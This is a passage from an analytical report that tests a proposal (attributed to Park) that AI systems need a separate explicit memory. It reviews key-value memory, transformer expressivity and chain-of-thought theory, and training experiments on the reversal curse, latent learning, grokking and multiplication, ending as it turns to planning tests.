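*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) traces attention back to a model that Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972. Kohonen's model stores all its key-value pairs in one matrix M. Each new pair adds the product of its key and value to M (ΔM = kᵀv), and a query q retrieves qM. A query about Anna would return a mixture of 0.9 Oslo and 0.1 Lima. Attention does the same calculation without the exponential step and the division that follows it.

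Kohonen's storage rule is Hebbian, like the one Park suggests for an explicit memory. So this simplified form of attention already stores information without gradient descent, which only trains the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries.

Gershman and colleagues propose a similar division in the brain, with keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex. They cite an experiment in which rats received shocks in one place. A day later the rats froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a different place. Briefly returning them to the original place made their fear specific again, unless they had hippocampal damage. On this interpretation, the content of the memory survived in the cortex, but the rats with hippocampal damage had lost the key to it. The researchers call the links between brains and key-value systems "speculative".

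Their account also offers an explanation of the feeling of knowing, which Park relies on for metacognition. People can say whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give the answer. A key-value memory could do this by checking whether a query matches any key before it retrieves the value. Ordinary attention partly discards information about how well the query matches, because its weights always sum to one. The queries (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) both give Oslo and Lima half the weight each, although the first matches both keys well and the second matches neither. A network could learn to get around this with a blank entry that takes most of the weight when every other match is weak. If the blank always scored 2 after scaling, it would take 0.69 of the weight for the weak query and 0.04 for the strong one.

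In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) showed a closer mathematical connection between a slightly modified transformer and existing models of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The modified transformer also developed activity patterns like those of place cells and grid cells, which fire according to an animal's location. Gershman and colleagues say that an ordinary transformer, with its fixed position codes, would not have produced these patterns. Whittington and colleagues base their case on the mathematics rather than on the matching patterns, so it is only as good as the hippocampal models they used.

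Park compares the transformer to the basal ganglia, complementary learning systems theory compares it to the neocortex, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares it to the hippocampus, on the grounds that transformers and the hippocampus both bind separate elements together and retrieve context from partial cues. Much of this disagreement may come from focusing on different parts of the transformer. Zhong and colleagues describe attention as a short-term memory, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as a long-term memory that gradient descent fills during training. Park's comparison with habit learning fits the feed-forward layers much better than it fits attention.

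A result that Gershman and colleagues review supports the long-term part of his claim. After gradient descent, the weights of a simple linear layer equal their starting values plus the sum, over all training steps, of each input multiplied by its error signal. An example that produces no error therefore doesn't change the weights.

The same result complicates his argument about forgetting. Gershman and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and then T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. When the researchers amplified the contributions that the digit examples had made to the weights, the network could classify digits again without retraining, so the earlier knowledge was still there but had become unreachable. However, the researchers needed a separate record of those contributions to do this. The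 weights contain only the total, so the network could not have recovered the knowledge by itself.

### The eight requirements

Park specifies what an artificial explicit memory would have to do. The memory receives a dense vector E and turns it into a sparse code S, a list of n numbers that are nearly all zero. Its state M consists of a table P, which links each position in the code to a dense vector, and a matrix A, which records how strongly the positions are associated with one another. At each step the memory returns a retrieved vector Y and an update ΔM to its state.

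For example, a dinner with a friend might activate 20 of 10,000 positions. The memory strengthens the links among those 20. When a photograph of the restaurant later activates five of them, the links activate the rest, and P reconstructs the original vector.

The table compares a transformer's context (the keys and values it stores as it reads) with each requirement. The right-hand column is this report's assessment, not Park's. F is the set of active positions in a code, σ keeps only the strongest activations, and sim measures similarity.

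| Requirement | Park's condition | Does the stored context meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse indexing | ‖S‖₀ ≪ n and PᵀS ≈ E: a few active positions point to the original vector | No. Keys are dense vectors. |
| Error-independent update | ∇ₚ,ₑΔM = 0: the update does not depend on a prediction p or its error e | Yes. The model computes keys and values directly from the input. |
| Associative construction | ΔAᵢⱼ > 0 for all i, j in F: positions that are active together become linked | Partly. New entries can include information from earlier ones, but earlier entries do not change. |
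| Pattern separation | sim(S₁, S₂) < sim(E₁, E₂): codes differ more than the inputs do | Not guaranteed. Training may separate keys, but nothing forces it to. |
| Pattern completion | S′ = σ(A·S_partial) and Y = PᵀS′ ≈ E: part of a memory recovers the whole | Often. A partial match can retrieve the right value, but may return a blend. |
| Dynamicity | Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + ΔMₜ: the memory changes with each input | Yes. Each token adds an entry. |
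| Instant plasticity | A partial cue at step t + 1 retrieves Eₜ | Yes. One exposure can be enough. |
| Adaptive forgetting | ΔAᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for i in F and j not in F: new learning weakens competing links | No. Entries keep their full strength until the system removes them. |

Some of the missing features matter more than others. Sparse codes help the brain because many memories share the same connections, and overlapping codes would interfere. A transformer gives each token its own slot, so storing a new item never damages an old one, and interference arises only at retrieval. Forgetting matters mainly when space runs out or old information becomes misleading. The lack of guaranteed separation is a bigger problem, because a model may mix up similar events when it has to remember many of them.

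Park's own design has some difficulty here too. A partial cue resembles the event it came from, so a code that strongly separates similar inputs may also separate the cue from its memory. His condition for completion avoids this by assuming that the cue's code falls entirely within the original one. He also uses codes from a single function for both separation and completion, whereas the brain seems to divide these jobs between the dentate gyrus and CA3. Anyone who builds the system will have to find a function that can do both.

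Attention also searches differently from the brain. It compares each query with every stored key, whereas Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*, say that the brain probably does not search its whole memory. Park objects to retrieval from databases partly because incomplete searches make outdated information hard to find and correct. But if the brain's searches are also incomplete, explicit memory can work despite that limitation.

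### Is the context only working memory?

Park can reply that the context corresponds to working memory, the short-term store people use to keep a phone number in mind while dialling. Amnesic patients can usually do that, but they lose the ability to remember the number an hour later. On his account, the models lack that ability too.

The comparison holds for how long the information lasts, since the system discards the stored keys and values when it has finished with a text. It is weaker in other respects. People can keep only a handful of items in mind, and they lose them when distracted. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a context that holds 256,000 tokens, which is enough for a long novel. The entries for the first page do not fade while the model reads the last.

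None of the eight conditions specifies how long a memory must last, so a system could meet them all and still lose everything at the end of a conversation. If duration separates working memory from explicit memory, Park needs a ninth condition. He would also have to explain why a context large enough for a year's work would not satisfy it.

His reply is strongest for long-term planning, because a project that produces 5,000 tokens a day would fill a 256,000-token context in less than two months. It is weakest for symbolic reasoning, since a mathematics problem usually fits on a page and HC could solve such problems despite her amnesia. Metacognition falls in between, because the context can show where a fact came from if the model has just read it, but not where the model learned something in training.

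### Learning to learn

Engineers designed attention, but it works as a reliable memory only after training. An untrained transformer stores keys and values, but its matrices are random, so a question about Anna would retrieve Oslo only by luck. Training shapes the matrices so that the question produces a query close to the right key. If Park said that attention is itself the separate memory system that training cannot supply, his claim that such a system is necessary might still hold, but current models would already have the system he says they lack.

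Slow training can produce a fast learner through meta-learning, which is practice on many small tasks. Each task contains new information that the network needs only for that task. Storing it in the weights therefore helps little with the next task, while a general procedure for picking up and using new information helps every time. Eventually the network learns within a task through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.

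Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024) studied a small case in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*. Each sequence consisted of objects followed by their labels, all represented as vectors. The last object had appeared earlier in slightly different form, and the network had to supply its missing label.

They first built a solution by hand. Each token's key is a weighted average of the token before it (2/3) and the token itself (1/3). The query for the missing label contains only the last object, also at weight 2/3, because the label itself is blank. If the vectors are unrelated and have length one, the query's match with the earlier label's key is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, while its match with the earlier object's own key is only 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Because the label's key matches better, the network completes the pair in one step. With vectors of at least 50 entries, this method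 was almost perfect, and it performed equally well on sequences of 10 to 1,000 tokens.

Burns and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on the same task. The transformers gained the ability through ordinary gradient training, and gained it sooner when the researchers added a direct connection between the values in the two layers. In this simple case, an error-driven process built a mechanism that stores a pair after one exposure without using an error. Two of Park's four marks of implicit memory, gradual learning and dependence on error, apply to the training but not to the trained network's learning in context. The other two, dense codes and automatic retrieval, still apply to learning in context.

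A defender can point out that such a network learns quickly only in ways its training prepared it for. This one can match pairs, but nothing suggests it could learn the rules of a new game. Experiments that compare learning in context with learning in the weights could test how far the learned procedure extends.

### What one pass can compute

To plan or reason, a network must compute with facts as well as store them. Mathematicians have proved limits on what a network can compute in a single pass through its layers, whatever its weights are.

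Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that researchers usually study these limits by comparing transformers with circuits. These circuits consist of simple gates that combine yes-or-no signals, including majority gates, which switch on when more than half of their inputs are on. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws on a proof that such circuits can approximate any fixed-depth transformer extremely closely. A single pass therefore cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. The main reason is that the number of sequential steps stays fixed as the input grows, even though the network does more work in parallel.

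This makes some changing situations hard for the network to track. Suppose a lamp is off and someone reads out a thousand entries, each recording whether a person pressed the switch. The network can count the presses all at once and check whether the total is odd, because their order doesn't matter. Now suppose five books stand on a shelf and someone reads out a thousand swaps, such as "first and third". Here the order matters, and no simple count gives the final arrangement of the books.

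Both are examples of a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that simulating automata in general is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, no fixed-depth transformer can simulate automata in general in one pass for inputs of every length. Even tracking the five books is hard in this sense. Deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets, a very simple form of planning, is also hard in this sense under a similar assumption.

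The theorem concerns networks that must handle lists of every length. For a list of limited length, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would need about 10 rounds and a million about 20. If each round took a few layers, a model with a hundred layers would have enough depth for any list that fits in its context. The theorem therefore does not explain why a large model would lose track after a few hundred swaps. Such a failure would more likely mean that training had not found this method.

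This affects Park's proposed test of whether a network can track a changing situation without writing down its state. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the difficulty to the transformer's lack of recurrent connections, which would feed the result of one step into the next. Older recurrent networks have these connections and also learn by gradient descent. A recurrent network might therefore pass the test without any separate memory, while a transformer might fail because it lacks them, so neither result would be much evidence about explicit memory.

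Park's requirement that updates not depend on error would rule out one way to improve a transformer's ability here. Zhong and colleagues report that DeltaNet, a variant with a different rule for updating its memory, can express more than ordinary transformers. Its delta rule compares what the memory currently returns for a key with the new value and corrects the difference, which makes it easy to replace "the red book is first" with "the red book is third". That difference is an error, and the correction is a small step of gradient descent carried out while the model reads.

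### What written steps and external stores add

A chain of thought gives a transformer the missing loop, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. For the five books, the model can write the new order after every swap, so that each step needs only the last order and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the model's power grows with the number of steps it may write for an input of length n:

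| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with working space proportional to log n, which probably excludes finding a route |
| About n | Any finite automaton, including the five books |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

About n² steps are enough to find out whether a route exists. The last row covers almost everything considered practical computation, although Merrill and Sabharwal warn that so many passes through a large model would probably take too much computing power. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves similar results for transformers that do arithmetic with very limited precision. Its main theorem is that a transformer can work through any circuit if it is allowed to write as many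 steps as the circuit has gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved their positive results by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tokens the transformer writes serve as a log of the machine's actions, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at a given place on the tape. This lets the context work as a memory with exact addresses. Dale Schuurmans had already obtained a similar result for a transformer with an external memory, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs no external memory.

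Attention naturally computes averages, which complicates the look-up because a count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 but as 3/20 at position 20. Merrill and Sabharwal pair the first average with 1/10 and the second with 1/20, then rescale each pair to length 1. This gives the same vector for a count of 3 at every position. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 only if the counts are equal.

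If the context can grow without limit, as the theory assumes, a chain of thought can already do all this, and an external store adds no new kind of computation. A real context has a fixed size. A model limited to its last 256,000 tokens has a finite number of possible contexts, so it is a finite automaton, though an enormous one. A store that can keep growing removes that limit, so the theoretical case for a separate memory applies to tasks that outgrow the context.

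Park may discount success that depends on written steps. He compares a model's written reasoning to using an abacus, which gives the right answer to anyone who follows the rules, even if they don't understand numbers. But his own memory module also follows rules. Its equations involve multiplication, addition and selecting the largest values, which a computer can do in polynomial time. A transformer with enough written steps could therefore simulate all eight requirements, though very inefficiently. If following rules disqualifies the simulation, he needs to explain why it does not disqualify the module.

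### What a network can express and what training finds

These theorems are about what a network can express, meaning what it could compute with the best possible weights. The negative results also apply to trained models, because training can't produce weights that don't exist. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may never find them, and many of the results rely on idealised versions of the transformer.

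The look-up in the Turing machine construction shows how wide the gap can be. For counts of 3 and 4, the dot product is about 0.997, while an exact match gives 1. In the example about Anna and Ben, a scale of 5 was enough to give the right item 98 per cent of the weight. Separating 3 from 4 equally well would take a scale of about 1,360, and larger neighbouring numbers would need a still higher one. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid the problem by assuming an idealised form of attention that ignores everything except the best matches. Training a real network might produce such large scales, a different method, or an approximation that fails on long inputs.

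If the necessity claim means that no setting of a transformer's weights could support the three functions, the results on chain of thought are strong evidence against it, at least for any function that a computer could carry out in polynomial time. The claim is more plausible if it means that gradient descent will not find the right weights. Park does not prove this, and the theorems on expressive power cannot prove it either. Burns and colleagues showed that training can find a fast memory for pairs, but finding a general method of planning or reasoning may be much harder.

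## Training experiments in which information was withheld

Researchers can learn what gradient descent finds by building the training data themselves and withholding some material. If a network then answers correctly on the withheld material, it can't be repeating a similar example. This removes Park's doubt about commercial models, whose developers may have added examples much like the test.

### Facts learned in one direction

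The best-known experiment of this kind used facts about made-up people. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the existing model further) on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some people the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. The researchers then gave the model a description and asked for the name. It was right 96.7 per cent of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, and never if they had put the name first.

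The model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. This did not change when the researchers reworded each fact 30 times, added facts about other people in both orders, enlarged the dataset or switched to another family of models. However, a model such as GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in its context.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 models, which had no such privacy training, showed the same imbalance.

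*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, the fact that every sparrow is a bird does not make every bird a sparrow. A model that fails to reverse a statement is therefore not always making a mistake, and a fair test uses a relation with a proper inverse, such as parent and child.

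### Latent learning

The reversal curse may be one case of a wider problem. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett described rats that explored a maze with no reason to look for food, and Edward Tolman later developed the idea. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but when they were hungry later, they ran straight to the food. Psychologists call this kind of learning, which has no use at the time, latent learning.

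Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that networks trained by gradient descent mostly fail to learn information that the current task doesn't require but a later one might. They can use what they do learn later only if the new task resembles the old one. The researchers propose that episodic memory fills this gap in animals. Some studies of rats and patients found that damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions impaired latent learning, but others did not. The team had a stake in the episodic memory proposal, since one member, James McClelland, helped create complementary learning systems theory.

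They tested it on four tasks. The simplest used 1,000 invented items and 20 relations, each with an inverse, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and all but 200 of them in reverse. The training data therefore contained ample evidence that these relations can be reversed, and about an eighth of the examples showed a fact and its reversal side by side. The model recalled those 200 facts well in the forward direction, but scored close to zero on their reversals.

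The codebook task is more revealing because it doesn't require reversing anything. Each of 4,096 codebooks paired 40 input symbols with output symbols drawn from a set of 128. Some training documents listed all the pairs in a codebook, some encoded a message with it, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers kept some of the listed pairs out of every encoded message.

Suppose codebook 17 turns K into 9, and this is one of those pairs. The trained network could recite the codebook correctly, including the entry for K, and could encode a K if the list was in its context. Without the list, it could still encode new messages that used the codebook's other symbols, but it scored close to zero on messages made up of symbols like K.

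The other two tasks were closer to ordinary language and behaviour. One used more natural text about a hierarchy of 1,100 invented things, and tested reversals, two-step deductions and facts that follow from category membership. The ordinary network did fairly well when it could rely on associations. For example, if the training text described many birds as having wings, the network could predict that eagles have them too, even if no document stated this. Its scores fell when the wrong answer choices came from the same branch of the hierarchy, which made the associations less useful.

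The last task recreated Tolman's mazes on a computer. Each maze contained 20 objects, and during training an agent had to find 15 of them. It passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. In one version the agent was trained by reinforcement learning from images, and in the other it learned to imitate the best routes from a text map. After training, the agent in both versions found the five objects much less often than the 15. Training had also required it to reproduce what it saw, so it had not simply ignored the five objects.

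The researchers then gave the networks an idealised external memory, which they call oracle retrieval because it always supplies the necessary information. Before each question, they placed in the context at least one earlier document or episode containing that information, mixed with irrelevant ones in most tasks. They did this during both training and testing.

| Task | What training left out | Ordinary network | With oracle retrieval |
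|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 200 of 20,000 reversed facts | Near zero | Very good |
| Codebooks | Any use of certain pairs in encoding | Near zero | Very good |
| Text about categories | Selected reversals and deductions | Fairly good with strong associations, worse without | Somewhat better, mainly when associations were weak |
| Mazes | 5 of 20 objects as goals in each maze | Poor, though wandering sometimes succeeded | Clearly better, but still well below the trained goals |

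The extra text alone does not explain the gains. On the reversal and codebook tasks, an ordinary network still failed when given far more training text per step. On the reversal task, retrieving irrelevant documents did not help either.

### Learning to use a memory

A further experiment suggests that a memory is not enough on its own. In the original reversal and codebook data, some training documents contained both information and an example of its use, such as a codebook followed by a message encoded with it. Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents but kept oracle retrieval. Scores on the withheld material fell to about 12 per cent for reversals and 6 per cent for codebooks, even though the information was in the context every time. In the mazes, an agent that had pursued only one goal per training episode also failed to reach the withheld objects, despite having retrieval.

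A store therefore supplies information, but the network has to learn how to use it. It learned this by gradient descent on documents in which using earlier text improved predictions, which is a form of meta-learning. Retrieval may have helped so little with the text about categories because that text had few clear examples from which the network could learn this.

These results are some of the best experimental support for Park's general position, because the networks had the necessary facts in their weights but could not use them flexibly. They used the same facts well when given them as retrieved episodes. Lampinen and colleagues cite Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), who compare the trade-off between capacity and flexibility in these two kinds of learning with similar trade-offs in people.

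However, the results do not support Park's particular design. In the language tasks, the store was a collection of old documents, which he does not count as explicit memory. It had no sparse codes, links between memories or adaptive forgetting. Once the documents were in the context, the model used them flexibly through attention, which gradient descent had trained.

The oracle also removes the hardest part of remembering, which is finding the right episode among thousands. In the text version of the mazes, the researchers had to choose routes that began at or near the agent's current position. Without the oracle, a memory system would have to make such choices itself, as retrieval systems in commercial products do. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided this problem, and they do not claim that retrieval is the only solution. A network could also train in advance on inferences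 drawn from what it has read, but someone would have to guess which inferences will matter.

### Repairs without a separate memory

Several teams have reduced or removed the reversal curse by changing the training, so the necessity claim is much weaker than it would be if a separate memory were the only cure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed copy. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared existing models and found that GLM scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama, which has a different training objective, scored zero.

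Such methods may only give the network practice in the missing direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with masked training, in which the network fills in hidden words. If the training sentence is "Alice taught Ben" and the program hides "Alice", the network has to work back from Ben to Alice. The researchers compared a network that could read the words on both sides of the gap with a standard left-to-right model that first saw a sentence with gaps and then had to predict the complete version.

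Both methods worked to some degree, scoring 100 and 99.5 per cent on the simple reversal task, 86.4 and 45 per cent on invented celebrities, and 60.2 and 16.7 per cent on comparisons between nonsense words. But when the researchers never hid the first name in the fact, every score dropped to zero. The sceptic is largely right about masked training, because it works only if the network sometimes has to predict the name that the reversed question will ask for.

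Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity for a fact and its reversal. The two patterns remained far apart, and a linear classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. The networks seem to have stored "Alice taught Ben" and "Ben's teacher was Alice" separately, though there may be a nonlinear link that the classifier could not detect.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a different repair in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added uninformative sentences to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A one-billion-parameter model then answered 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. This improvement is harder to attribute to practice, because the training data did not include the reversed facts.

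The researchers explain this with a proof about a transformer with one layer. In the proof, the network adds a vector for a name to a vector for a relation and has to produce another name:

Alice + husband → Bob

Alice + name → Alice

Bob + name → Bob

The reversed question is Bob + wife. The vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the one for "husband", and the vector for "name" is zero. Many settings of the weights fit the training facts, and gradient descent tends towards the simplest by a certain mathematical measure. The simplest setting gives all the possible wives the same score if the network has seen only facts of the first kind, but gives Alice the highest score once the other two kinds are included.

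The proof assumes that the network already treats "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which is a large part of what it must learn to reverse the fact. The experiment also left half the questions unanswered. Even so, it suggests that a network can sometimes infer a reversed fact from training that never stated it in that direction.

Park uses the reversal curse as evidence that language models lack semantic memory. The repairs undermine that argument, because they show that the curse depends on what a network is trained to do and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. But the separate entries suggest that a network can pass a reversal test without having the single, flexible concept Park has in mind.

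### Combining two facts

Reversal involves only one fact, but much ordinary reasoning combines several. Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born. Language models have often failed at such two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately. Writing "Michelle" first makes the problem easier because it splits it into two separate questions. A harder test is whether training can teach a network to combine the facts without writing the intermediate answer.

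In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built an artificial world of 2,000 items and 40,000 facts. An eight-layer transformer was trained on every fact individually and on many two-hop combinations, none of which involved a reserved 5 per cent of the facts. The researchers then tested it on new combinations of the other facts, to check whether it had learned the rule, and on combinations of the reserved facts, to check whether the rule extended to facts it had never had to combine.

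After about 14,000 training steps, the network's accuracy on its training data was almost perfect, but it had never scored more than 9.2 per cent on new combinations of facts from that data. Most developers would have stopped there, but the researchers continued for about 50 times as long, and the score rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

A likely explanation is that the general method eventually requires less storage than memorising. The training data contained 7.2 combinations for every unreserved fact, or about 274,000. A network that memorised everything would need about 314,000 entries, including the single facts. A network that looked up one fact and then the next would need at most 80,000, even if it kept two copies of each fact. The training procedure slightly penalises large weights, which gradually favours the method that stores less.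 Consistent with this explanation, the network learned the rule sooner when the data contained more combinations per fact, while a larger dataset with the same ratio made no difference.

However, the network still scored zero on the reserved facts after two million steps. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Because it had never needed a reserved fact in the second position, it had never stored a copy in the upper layers. The rule worked only for facts that had already filled that position, so it failed the test of symbolic reasoning used here.

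The same kind of network passed that test when Wang and colleagues trained it to compare two items, such as two people's ages. It learned to compare items whose facts had never appeared in a comparison during training. A comparison needs both facts at the same time, so the network could look them up in the same layers and needed only one copy of each. So the same learning algorithm and type of network can produce a general rule for one problem and a restricted rule for another, depending on how the problem fits the layers.

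If the missing copies cause the failure, a network that uses the same weights in every layer should do better, because its facts are available at every depth. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights improved performance on the reserved facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a weight-sharing network learned to combine the reserved facts after about a million steps. It needed only about 300,000 when the training data showed each reserved fact in both positions, paired with a familiar fact.

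He and colleagues then taught the trained network 2,000 new facts without showing them in combination. The network could often use a new fact straight away as the first of two steps but failed when the new fact had to come second, whereas a person who understood the rule would manage both. For example, if the network had already learned where a dentist was born and was then taught that he was Priya's dentist, it could often answer where Priya's dentist was born. It could not answer if it had learned who her dentist was first and his birthplace later.

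These failures show a limit on what the networks learned from their training data. Sharing weights removed part of this limit without adding a separate memory, and more varied training examples shortened the training, but neither change produced a rule that worked immediately for every new fact.

### When trained knowledge beats a store

Wang and colleagues also found a task that reversed the advantage of retrieval. They withheld some people's ages but provided comparisons involving those people. For example, the data might include the facts that Ann is older than Carl, who is 40, and that Ben is younger than Dora, who is 35. It follows that Ann is older than Ben. The network had to find such links among thousands of facts without writing out intermediate steps.

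After prolonged training, the model answered 99.3 per cent of the questions correctly. It had also worked out most of the missing values without being trained to do so. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, received an average of 5,400 relevant facts in its context and scored 33.3 per cent, the score expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's best score was only 37.3 per cent, achieved when it also received retrieved facts and answered directly.

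The comparison is uneven because the small network had trained extensively on these facts and the commercial models had not. Newer models might also do much better. Still, the small network integrated thousands of scattered facts in its weights, which the other models did not do even with the right information in their context. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that weights hold only rigid habits while a separate memory supplies the flexibility. Wang and colleagues regard the two kinds of memory as complementary, because weights compress and connect information but lose details, while a separate store keeps the details and can show where they came from.

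### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication follows an exact rule, and each problem has one right answer. Park has proposed withholding it from a model's training altogether, but existing studies test only the narrower question of whether a network can learn it from examples. Long multiplication requires keeping a running total. In 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4, or 8. The tens are 1 × 4 plus 2 × 3, or 10, which leaves 0 in the tens place and carries 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4, so the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, a digit in the middle of the answer can depend on four such products and on everything carried from the right.

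Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 problems of this size. When the examples contained only questions and answers, it got about 81 per cent of the digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole answers. It soon learned the digits at both ends but never learned most of the middle ones. A 12-layer network did no better. Size does matter, however. In earlier work that the researchers cite, a model with two billion weights reached 95 per cent before it stopped improving.

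The researchers compared this network with an identical one trained on examples that at first included all the written working. After each pass through the data, the training program deleted a little more from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The second network got every test problem right without writing any working.

The model's first layer calculated products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the products it needed. The model had therefore learned through training to use attention to store intermediate results temporarily, as the sufficiency view would predict.

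Bai and colleagues also fixed the failure without using written working. They added a second penalty to the loss that trained the network to predict the running total as it produced each digit, and its accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The failing and successful networks had essentially the same design, and all learned by gradient descent, so a missing kind of memory can't explain the difference. With the ordinary loss, training had stalled at a point where the network could improve no further without first learning to keep the total.

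The experiment suggests that a model trained by gradient descent can learn the procedure with suitable instruction, but it does not show that the model would discover the procedure alone. The researchers knew that the running total mattered and built it into the training, so a defender of the necessity claim could object that they supplied the crucial idea. But teachers also show children how to carry, and few people would conclude from this that the children lack explicit memory.

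Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, because a middle digit depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Wei arranged binary numbers in a grid where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with just 321 parameters learned the steps from numbers of two to six bits, then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in the tests.

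This is striking evidence that layout matters, but Wei built much of the solution into the setup. The grid contained the product of every pair of bits, the model was trained on the correct next state of the grid at each step, and the program rounded the results to whole numbers so that small errors could not accumulate. Transformers given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on larger grids. His result therefore shows that gradient descent can learn an exact rule that extends far beyond its training examples, at least when the architecture and layout suit the problem.

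### From small networks to large ones

Most of these networks were tiny compared with commercial ones and were trained on closed, artificial worlds. Their successes show what gradient descent can produce, but a larger network with richer data might succeed where they failed.

Ordinary text presents well-known facts in many wordings and in both directions, so a large model may get the practice that researchers withheld from the small ones. It is also full of associations like those that helped in the task about categories. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model learned from separate documents that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model sometimes answered in German. They suspect that associations were enough for this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually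 low.

Golovneva and colleagues say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because a few facts appear very often in ordinary text and most appear rarely. A large model could do well on a test about famous people and still be unable to reverse a fact it read once about an obscure person. An average score would hide this difference, so researchers need to know how often, and in which direction, a fact appeared in the training data.

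In other ways, the artificial data may make learning too easy. Wang and colleagues gave their network 7.2 combinations for every fact and trained it far beyond the usual stopping point. Ordinary text may contain no sentence that combines two particular facts, and developers do not normally repeat a large collection of text hundreds of times. A rule that emerges under these conditions might never emerge in commercial training.

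The tasks also cover only part of Park's claim. They test how flexibly a network can use facts and rules, which concerns symbolic reasoning and semantic memory. The mazes required short routes to a single object, not plans revised over weeks, and none of the experiments tested whether a network could tell which of its own answers were likely to be wrong.

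## Tests of long-term planning

Long-term planning involves several abilities. Someone moving house has to put the jobs in a workable order, because the van can't come before she has the keys. She also has to complete a long list of small jobs without a serious mistake, and keep the move in mind for two or three months while dealing with work and family. Researchers have tested language models on versions of all these abilities, though seldom in the same experiment, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

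Most published tests involve planning within the context, which Park concedes models can do. He claims that a year-long project needs episodic memory, because the model has to stay consistent with work that no longer fits in the context.

### Finding a valid plan

Putting actions in a workable order is the easiest ability to test, because a program can check the answer. Researchers usually write the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which sets out the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. If a truck and a package are in Paris and the package has to reach London, a valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Specialised programs called planners have solved such problems for decades.

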